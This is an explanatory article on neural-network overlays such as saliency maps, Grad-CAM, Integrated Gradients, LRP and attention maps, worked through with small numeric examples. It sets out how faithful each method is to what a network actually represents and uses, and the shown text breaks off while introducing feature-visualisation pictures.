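# Overlays that show what a neural network represents, and how far they can be trusted

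## What an overlay shows and what would make it faithful

An overlay displays a neural network's internal values, or the labels it has produced, on top of the corresponding image or text. A familiar kind is the heat map, such as a photograph of an elephant with red over the head and blue towards the edges. Engineers and researchers use overlays to find out what a network has detected and what its answer depended on. But viewers already know where the elephant is, so a red patch on it looks right whether or not it accurately reflects what the network did.

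### From pixels to class scores

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies the numbers in each small neighbourhood by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, and usually replaces negative sums with zero. The results are called activations, and the next layer processes them in the same way. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer applies the same weights at every position, so each set of weights acts as a detector for one type of pattern. Each detector is called a channel and has one activation at each position of a grid over the image. Channels in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. The grid gets coarser in later layers, and channels in late layers respond to things like wheels or faces.

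*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the final steps of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions. For each class, it then multiplies the 2,048 averages by that class's weights and adds the results. This gives 1,000 class scores (logits), for "African elephant", "barn" and so on, which a final formula turns into probabilities.

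A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer recomputes the lists, mixing in information from other positions. The model then outputs a score for each token that could come next or, if it classifies film reviews, scores for "positive" and "negative". Transformers, the design behind today's language models, can also process images once software has cut them into small square patches.

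One more term is needed. A gradient is how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Mucsányi and colleagues take a single pixel of a cat photograph with the colour values 232, 216 and 231, raise the first value to 233, and suppose that the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel gives roughly the gradient for that value:

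∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x)) / δ

Here f is the class score, x is the list of all pixel values, and δeᵢ is a small change δ to the i-th value alone. Computing the gradients this way would take a separate run of the network for every value, so in practice people use one forward and one backward pass, which give all the gradients at once. The gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, and don't measure how the score would change if the whole cat were removed.

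### Three things to draw

An activation overlay shows where a detector responds. It colours the image by the activations of one channel, or of a combination of channels that a person has named.

An attribution overlay gives each part of the input a number for how much that part mattered to one particular output score. For example, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) includes code that produces separate maps for "chow" and "Egyptian cat" from one photograph of a dog and a cat. It uses Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights late channels by their gradients. The oldest version for neural networks, the saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. A large gradient means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes metaphorically as the network "looking at" that pixel.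 Attribution methods can also disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an example in which several methods rank the words of one sentence by their importance to its sentiment score, and the average correlation between the rankings is 0.01.

Other overlays show recognised labels, which are the system's outputs. Examples are the boxes that an object detector puts around cars and pedestrians, and the coloured regions of a segmentation network, which gives every pixel a class. A box with the word "pedestrian" is good evidence that the system classified something there as a pedestrian. It doesn't show which pixels led to that classification, or whether the part of the system that controls the brakes used it.

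### How software draws a heat map, and what gets lost

Suppose Grad-CAM has produced a 7 by 7 grid of numbers for the elephant. Software stretches this grid over the 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and smooths it by blending neighbouring cells. The resulting overlay has 50,176 pixels, all computed from only 49 numbers. If the edge of the red area seems to follow the curve of an ear, that curve comes from the blending formula.

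The stretching also rests on the shaky assumption that each cell is about the pixels directly beneath it. An activation in a late layer depends on a much wider region, called its receptive field. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds on the finding that a pixel's influence fades gradually with distance, like a bell curve, and argues that ordinary stretching from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 ignores this. Mucsányi and colleagues call the stretching "not theoretically justified". They add that a map can in the worst case miss the pixel responsible for the answer, though the known examples are artificial and such maps do fairly well in tests.

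A more ordinary problem is that the underlying grid is often coarse. *MalariAI* (2026), a system for classifying cells in malaria blood smears, fed its classifier crops of 64 by 64 pixels, which left the last layer with a grid of about 2 by 2. That was too coarse to separate the blood cell from the thin margin around it. A layer with a 4 by 4 grid did better than chance. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, found the same limit in brain scans. Pituitary tumours filled 1.41% of the image on average, or about 0.9 of a cell on an 8 by 8 grid, and the Grad-CAM++ method placed its peak inside the tumour in only 0.7% of cases. They argue from geometry that a target should cover about four grid cells for a single coarse layer to locate it reliably. When they added a 30 by 30 layer to their own method, its hit rate on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. Viewers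 can't see how coarse the grid was from the finished overlay, because a map made from four grid cells looks as smooth as one made from 900.

An overlay can also hide whether a region counted for or against a class. fchollet's code sets negative values to zero, so a region that counted against "elephant" looks the same as one that made no difference. Other software takes absolute values, which makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both ways, once with absolute values and once with separate colours for positive and negative. Many methods return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, and a common way of merging them loses the sign by keeping only the largest magnitude. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, warn that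 this changes what the map means.

When software divides every value in a map by the map's maximum, the overlay no longer shows absolute size. The highest value always becomes 1 and gets the strongest colour, so a peak of 8 in one photograph and a peak of 0.08 in the next both appear as the same deep red. Tětková and colleagues, who were explaining a network that finds damaged barley kernels, suggest dividing a whole set of maps by one shared number. They prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because a single outlier can distort the scale.

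Colouring an overlay can add patterns that are not in the data. fchollet uses "jet", a rainbow scale that runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a study of colour scales, repeats an old principle of the field that brightness should rise steadily with the value, or viewers will see boundaries that do not exist. Jet breaks this principle because it is brightest in the middle. The code also colours the small grid before enlarging it, so a pixel halfway between a blue cell and a red one can turn out purple, which is not on the scale. How much this matters depends on the use. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) had people predict a classifier's answers with the help of either jet overlays or images with the unimportant parts blurred, and found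 no significant difference between the two. The rainbow may not mislead people who only want to know roughly where the red is, but it could mislead someone tracing the edge of a lesion.

Finally, the code multiplies the coloured map by 0.4 and adds it to the photograph. The elephant's outline shows through from the photograph, which supplies the fine detail that the map lacks.

### Faithful, plausible, well placed

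*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that the literature often conflates. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For overlays, the definition of faithfulness must be slightly broader, because an activation overlay can accurately show what a network represents without concerning any prediction.

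Jacovi and Goldberg show that a heat map can be plausible without being faithful by imagining a text classifier with a deceptive map. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, even though none of the maps shows how the model reached its answer. Asking people to grade the maps for faithfulness would not help. They would have to know already how the model reached its answers, in which case they would not need the maps. Without that knowledge, they can only judge how plausible a map looks.

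We can treat a heat map as a claim and test it. If the highlighted words mattered most, deleting them should change the output. But every such test relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation, because anything simpler than the model loses information and so will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. That seems the right standard for overlays too, since drawing one already discards so much information.

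Localisation is easier to measure than faithfulness, but it doesn't test what the network relied on. People mark the object in each image, and a program checks how closely the map matches the mark. In one early evaluation that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, the researchers kept the area above 20% of the map's maximum, drew the tightest box around its largest connected piece, and counted a success if this box and the human one shared at least half of their combined area. A program that drew the same blob in the middle of every picture would often succeed, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. In the everyday photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the marked objects filled 44.4% of the image on average, so a point chosen at random would land on the object nearly half the time.

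The reverse error, in which a faithful map scores badly, is harder to spot. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that their maps were much better placed for meningiomas, which have sharp margins, than for gliomas, which spread into the surrounding tissue, although the two kinds of tumour covered a similar number of cells. Reasoning from anatomy, they suspect that the classifier relies partly on swelling outside the marked tumour. If they are right, a map that faithfully showed the swelling would lose points for it. Sometimes it is unclear what people should mark. Tětková and colleagues ask whether the right region on a barley kernel with torn skin is the bare patch or its border.

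### Represented and used

A toy network makes the separation complete. Let it have two detectors in its last layer. One responds to horses, with average activation h, and the other to a photographer's watermark, with average activation w. The score for "horse" is

score = 0 × h + 2 × w

| Photograph | h | w | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with watermark | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Horse without watermark | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
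| Empty field with watermark | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If every horse picture in the training data came from the same watermarking photographer, this network would do very well on similar pictures, and at least one real classifier made much the same mistake. An overlay of the horse detector's activations on the first photograph highlights the horse. The overlay is accurate, since the detector does respond there, and it matches any outline a person would draw. But the detector's response has no effect on the decision. The gradient of the score with respect to h is 0, and removing the horse would not change the answer. An attribution overlay for the same score would highlight the corner with the watermark. That map would be faithful, but it would fail a localisation test and look broken to most viewers.

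The horse picture is faithful if it is captioned "the network detects a horse here", but false if it is captioned "this is why the network answered horse".

The same thing happens without images. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a network that takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. Only the sum of all three reaches the output. Given 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the answer is 9. A display that labeled the first value "sum of the first two numbers" would be right every time, but changing that 5 to 50 would leave the answer at 9.

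*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, separates four things that can be true of an internal state: it carries information about something, the information is useful for the task, the information is in a format that later stages could easily read, and later stages actually use it. The toy's horse detector lacks only the last. Whether it counts as a representation depends on the definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the model use the information and that the state could be wrong, as when a horse detector responds to a cow. By that definition, the toy does not represent horses. Machine learning researchers mostly use "representation" more loosely, for any state that carries information, and an activation overlay can show by itself that a network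 represents something only in this loose sense.

Trained networks contain unused information too. Researchers often look for information in a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the tense of a verb, from the model's internal states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties even when the model could not use them for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from the internal states, measured how the predictions changed, and found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to whether the model needed it.

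For images, the most telling example comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which starts with classifiers that rely heavily on the background of a photograph. The researchers retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the correct answer. The new classifier relied mainly on the object in the foreground. The detectors it needed already existed but had been given too little weight, so the retraining was like changing the toy's weights from 0 and 2 to 2 and 0. Because the earlier layers did not change, an activation overlay of those detectors would look exactly the same before and after the retraining.

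## How heat maps of importance are computed

Researchers have proposed many formulas for attribution, and the best-known ones date from 2013 to 2017. Some measure how the network's output changes when part of the image is removed, and others measure how it changes when a pixel is altered slightly. Two correctly computed maps of the same output can therefore look different.

### Covering part of the image

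The most direct method, occlusion, hides a region and measures how far the score falls:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with region i covered)

Here S is the class score, x is the image and Rᵢ is the attribution of region i. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face changed the top answer from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Another of their examples resembles the toy network with the horse and the watermark. The channel that responded most strongly in the last convolutional layer picked out people's faces, but the class score depended on a dog.

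Occlusion is slow. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels over a 224 by 224 photograph takes 625 runs of the network. The map also depends on the size of the square. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues found in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. This may be because a small square covers only one of several redundant features. If either eye is enough for the network to recognise a dog, covering one eye changes nothing, so both eyes get an attribution of zero.

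A grey square is also a new object in the picture, and the network may react to it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an alternative from 2017 that fills the gap with several patches that would fit the surroundings and averages the results. They consider it the most promising approach to this kind of attribution but think it requires too much computation to be practical. Ancona and colleagues say it can take up to hours for a single image.

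### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the many runs with a single backward pass. They start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but for images very close to a given photograph it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradients play the part of the weights:

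S(x′) ≈ w · x′ + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at the given photograph

The saliency map shows the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour values.

Simonyan and colleagues entered the method in a 2013 contest for locating objects, where it had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on images in which the objects were marked, had an error rate of 29.9%. The result is impressive for a network trained only on image labels, but it also depended on a program that separates objects from their background by colour, using starting points taken from the saliency map. They added this step because the map might show only the most distinctive part of an object.

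Plain gradient maps look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offer an explanation. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the classification stayed correct throughout, but the gradients for one pixel swung sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this n times and average:

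M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

The maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they hardly changed after 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. This tests only whether a map is plausible. They point out that the scattered dots might accurately describe how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove true information.

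*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise gives many of the copies impossible pixel values. For example, it makes a black pixel darker than black in half of the copies. By the paper's measure, these impossible values account for up to 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map.

Another variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference between gradients and gradient times input with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next euro should go into the second investment. If the person has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so most of the capital will come from the first. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who takes a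 gradient map for a list of contributions confuses them.

In a deep network, the products only approximate each input's contribution, except in special designs such as B-cos networks, which compute each score as an exact weighted sum of the inputs. If black is stored as zero, the products for a black ball on a white background are always zero, so the map can't highlight the ball however much the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that a sharp edge in a photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

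### Integrated Gradients

Gradients can also miss an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A simple network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although raising x from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output is 1. The network has saturated, meaning that more of the same evidence no longer changes the score.

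Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It fades the image in from the baseline, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline in the example is 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path to 2 and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

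The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum and adding steps if it isn't close to S(x) − S(x′). They needed up to 1,000 steps for a translation system.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages each input's effect on the output, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". Researchers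 have since proved further limits on Integrated Gradients.

The choice of baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the body of a black camera gets no attribution. Mucsányi and colleagues think random noise is often a better baseline, while Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black for images because it makes edges look cleaner.

Still, the method has led to discoveries about networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw that they could confirm from the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

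### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods produce clearer pictures by altering the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward was positive. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, a method for tracing activations back to pixels, instead lets a signal through if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The effect on single signals looks like this:

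| Number entering the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A pixel shows up in a guided map only if at least one path from it to the output has active units and positive gradients throughout, according to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Most other pixels are exactly zero, which makes the map crisp.

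Guided backpropagation can miss inputs that raise the output by reducing something the network subtracts. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), raising x from 0.5 raises the output in this way, and the gradient is 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU on the way back is −1, so guided backpropagation stops it and returns 0. The maps also depend very little on the class being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show nearly identical guided maps for "cat" and "dog". Guided backpropagation also fails the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

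Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ)] × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i added to unit j's input, and bⱼ is a constant that unit j adds. A tiny number added to the denominator keeps it away from zero. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and no constant, and it received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes a relevance of 4 to the first and 2 to the second.

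Ancona and colleagues proved that this version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, so it has the same trouble with saturation. With some other nonlinear steps, the maps become meaningless. The sigmoid function, for instance, turns an input of 0.01 into about 0.5. LRP in effect uses the ratio of output to input, about 50, where the true gradient is about 0.25. A few such units can dominate the map.

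DeepLIFT, from 2017, avoids saturation by comparing every unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input, but its scores can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks whose outputs match for every input. For inputs of 3 and 1, DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

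The table shows the importance score each method gives the input of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with 0 as the baseline where the method needs one.

| Method | Introduced | What it measures | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2013 | Fall in the score when the input is removed | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 2013 | Effect of a tiny change | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | Positive signals along active paths | 0 |
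| LRP | 2015 | Share of the score passed back layer by layer | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2016 | Contribution if the network were linear | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | Average effect of a tiny change near the input | About 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2017 | Difference from the baseline, passed back layer by layer | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | Change in the score built up on the way from the baseline | 1 |

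### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), from 2016, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It suits networks that end like ResNet-50, with a weighted sum of channel averages. Since the order of adding does not matter, one can apply the weights first and postpone the averaging:

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

Class activation mapping (CAM) gives each cell (i, j) the value Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j), where Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in that cell and wₖ is the channel's weight for the class. The average of these values over all cells is the class score, apart from any constant that the network adds. CAM therefore shows exactly where the score came from in the network's last step. However, it requires a network that computes the score this way, so anyone with another kind of network would have to rebuild and retrain it.

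Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the class score over the cells of the grid:

αₖ = average over (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2 by 2 grid. The first is [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and has a weight of 0.5. The second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]] and has a weight of −1. Multiplying each grid by its weight and adding the results gives [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The final ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, giving [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which removes the evidence against the class in the lower-right cell.

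The loss can be serious. In a network of the CAM type with weights in this proportion, the two channels' evidence for and against the class would cancel out and add nothing to the score, but the overlay would still show a bright red corner. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because maps without it sometimes covered more than the object and did worse at localisation. They also propose a version with the gradients reversed, which in the example shows only the lower-right cell. Looking at both maps is an easy precaution against this loss.

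Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel that affects the score. If a channel raises the score in one cell and lowers it by the same amount in another, its average gradient is zero and it doesn't contribute to the map. This cannot happen in a CAM-type network, where a channel's gradient is the same in every cell, but it can in networks whose later layers treat positions differently.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 images. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful. They may be right, but 0.254 is weak agreement between two methods that are supposed to show what the same answer depends on.

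In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals, which the team takes as a sign of robustness. But the network now gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. A map can evidently highlight the dog clearly even when the network gives the dog's class almost no probability.

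### Old methods and new ones in 2026

Grad-CAM and its variants are still in everyday use, as the studies of malaria and brain tumours show. Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are standard baselines for new methods. SmoothGrad, LRP and guided backpropagation have become less prominent. For example, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites all three as earlier work but does not list them among the methods it compares with.

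Occlusion has returned in a more elaborate form. Gu and colleagues divide an image into 64 regions and search for the set that best supports the network's answer when the rest are hidden. The usual search picks the best single region, then the best one to add to it, and so on. Ranking all 64 this way takes 2,080 runs of the network and can miss regions that are useful only in combination. Their method, TRACE, instead tries many random sets of a fixed size, keeps the most successful ones, and samples more sets like them.

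Search methods of this kind score highest on tests that reveal or hide regions in order of importance, partly because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. The sets of regions they find can also correct a model's mistakes, which is more independent evidence of their value. In a test of false answers about what a picture contains, a single intervention based on a TRACE set corrected 94.44% of cases for one image-and-text model and 96.00% for another.

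### Attention maps

Transformers compute attention weights as they run, and these seem to provide a heat map without extra calculation. When a layer mixes information between tokens, the weights determine how much comes from each. They are positive and add up to 1. To draw them over a text, software shades each word by its weight. An image transformer typically cuts a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 196 patches and adds one extra token that gathers information for the final answer. The 196 weights that this token gives to the patches form a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph like a Grad-CAM map.

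A large attention weight can have a small effect, because the model multiplies it by a vector computed from the token it is assigned to. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. A model with 12 layers and 12 sets of weights (heads) per layer also produces 144 maps for every input, so someone looking for a map that seems sensible will probably find one.

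Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines them into a single map. It averages the heads in each layer to get a table of weights A. It then mixes this table equally with the identity table I, in which each token attends only to itself, because every layer also passes on a copy of each token's previous state. Finally it multiplies the tables of all L layers:

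Rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₁ + I)

Suppose a two-layer model reads two tokens, and in both layers the second token gives half of its attention to the first and half to itself. Rollout mixes these weights equally with the residual connection, which carries each token's state forward unchanged, so the shares become 0.25 and 0.75. Over two layers, the first token's share of the second token's state grows to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. Rollout follows information through the layers, but it leaves out the value vectors that the attention weights multiply and everything the model does between attention steps. It has no negative values, so it cannot show evidence against an answer, and it gives the same map for every class.

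Researchers had already argued about whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads words in sequence. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For many texts, they could also find very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. They argued that if two contradictory heat maps go with the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

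Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, which no trained model does. On some datasets, they found it harder to train a whole model to predict the same answers with different weights. They also gave the weights to a simpler model, which did better with the original ones than with the artificial ones, so the original weights contained useful information about the words. On some datasets, though, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could hardly explain much there.

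Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but not that a particular attention map is faithful. The two sides disagreed partly because Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to be the only possible account of an answer, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted one of several. Heat maps over text are usually presented without saying that other explanations are possible, so Jain and Wallace's criticism still applies to them. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) still warn in *Jacobian Scopes* that attention scores do not directly measure a token's influence and can mislead.

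Another problem with attention maps of images is that many show bright spots in empty sky or on blank walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Timothée Darcet and colleagues traced these spots to a small share of tokens with unusually large values. These tokens contained little information about their own patch but a lot about the image as a whole. The team concluded that large models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches as storage. When they trained models with a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the spots disappeared. In 2025, Nick Jiang and colleagues traced the spots to a small set of neurons and showed that moving these neurons' large activations to an extra token cleans up the maps without retraining the model.

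The bright spots correctly marked tokens to which the model gave large weights, but their positions were wrong. By the later layers, those tokens no longer described the pieces of sky where the overlay drew them.

### Highlighting the words that matter

For language models, the question is usually which earlier words led to the next one. *Jacobian Scopes* answers it with gradients. Before a model chooses a word, it computes a final list of numbers, y, from which it derives the scores of all possible next tokens. The Jacobian Jₜ is a table that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of input token t on each number in y. With lists of 2,048 numbers, it has about 4.2 million entries for every token. Liu and colleagues avoid computing it in full by choosing one direction v in which to measure the change in y:

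Influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

The influence of token t is the furthest that y can move in direction v when t changes by a tiny, fixed amount. A single backward pass gives the influence of every token. In one example, this pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for running the model.

The choice of v determines what the highlighting explains. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen word, so it is closely related to the 2013 saliency map. Applied to a small Llama model, it traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope uses the direction that changes the probabilities of all next words the most. This is useful in translation, where several words may be equally good and a map for just one of them would be arbitrary. Temperature Scope uses the direction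 of y itself. Making y longer spreads the scores further apart, so this version highlights the tokens that affect the model's confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the highlighting by blanking out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. They did this for six models on two datasets. These are the average changes for the smallest Llama model on passages whose last word depends on clues far back in the text:

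| Tokens chosen by | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Chance | −0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 |

All the gradient methods find tokens that matter far more than random ones, but the differences between the methods are small. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best scope was significantly better than the older methods, though choosing the best scope in each case slightly favors the scopes. Integrated Gradients did best in one of the other two cases, a Gemma model translating from German.

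Like other gradient methods, the scopes measure only the effects of tiny changes. Because they measure influence as a length, they also don't show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely. Some highlights may have little to do with a token's meaning. When a model had to continue a random series of numbers, the most recent numbers had a strong influence, as expected, but so did some of the first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that receive large attention weights almost regardless of their content. The forecast was sensitive to those tokens, but that does not mean the model found anything informative in the numbers.

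## How internal concepts are drawn on images

A heat map over an elephant's head shows where the network responded, but not whether it responded to the ears, the trunk or the texture of the skin. To show what the network detected, an overlay also needs units that a person can name or at least recognise. Channels are the obvious candidates because each already has its own grid of activations.

### Naming a channel

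In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published *Network Dissection*, a method that names channels automatically. It relies on a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours, using about 1,200 labels. For each channel, the program finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It stretches the channel's grid to the size of each photograph and marks every pixel above that level. Then it compares the marked pixels with the pixels under each label by their intersection over union (IoU):

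IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

The channel takes the name of the label with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

Suppose a channel marks 10,000 pixels across all the photographs, people have labelled 8,000 pixels "lamp", and 3,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 10,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.2 and the channel easily qualifies as a lamp detector. But the cutoff is low. If only 700 pixels overlapped, the IoU would be 700 / 17,300, or just over 0.04, and the channel could still be called "lamp" even though 93% of the pixels it marks are not on lamps. This may still be far better than chance, since lamps fill a tiny part of most photographs, but someone who sees "lamp" on an overlay will probably expect a closer match.

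The names also come from a fixed list, so a channel that detects something nobody outlined, such as a V shape, gets the closest available label or none. Because of the 0.5% cutoff, the name describes only the channel's strongest responses.

### Pictures of what a channel responds to

A picture may convey a concept that no word describes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues published in 2018, covers a photograph with small synthetic pictures of what the network responds to at each position.

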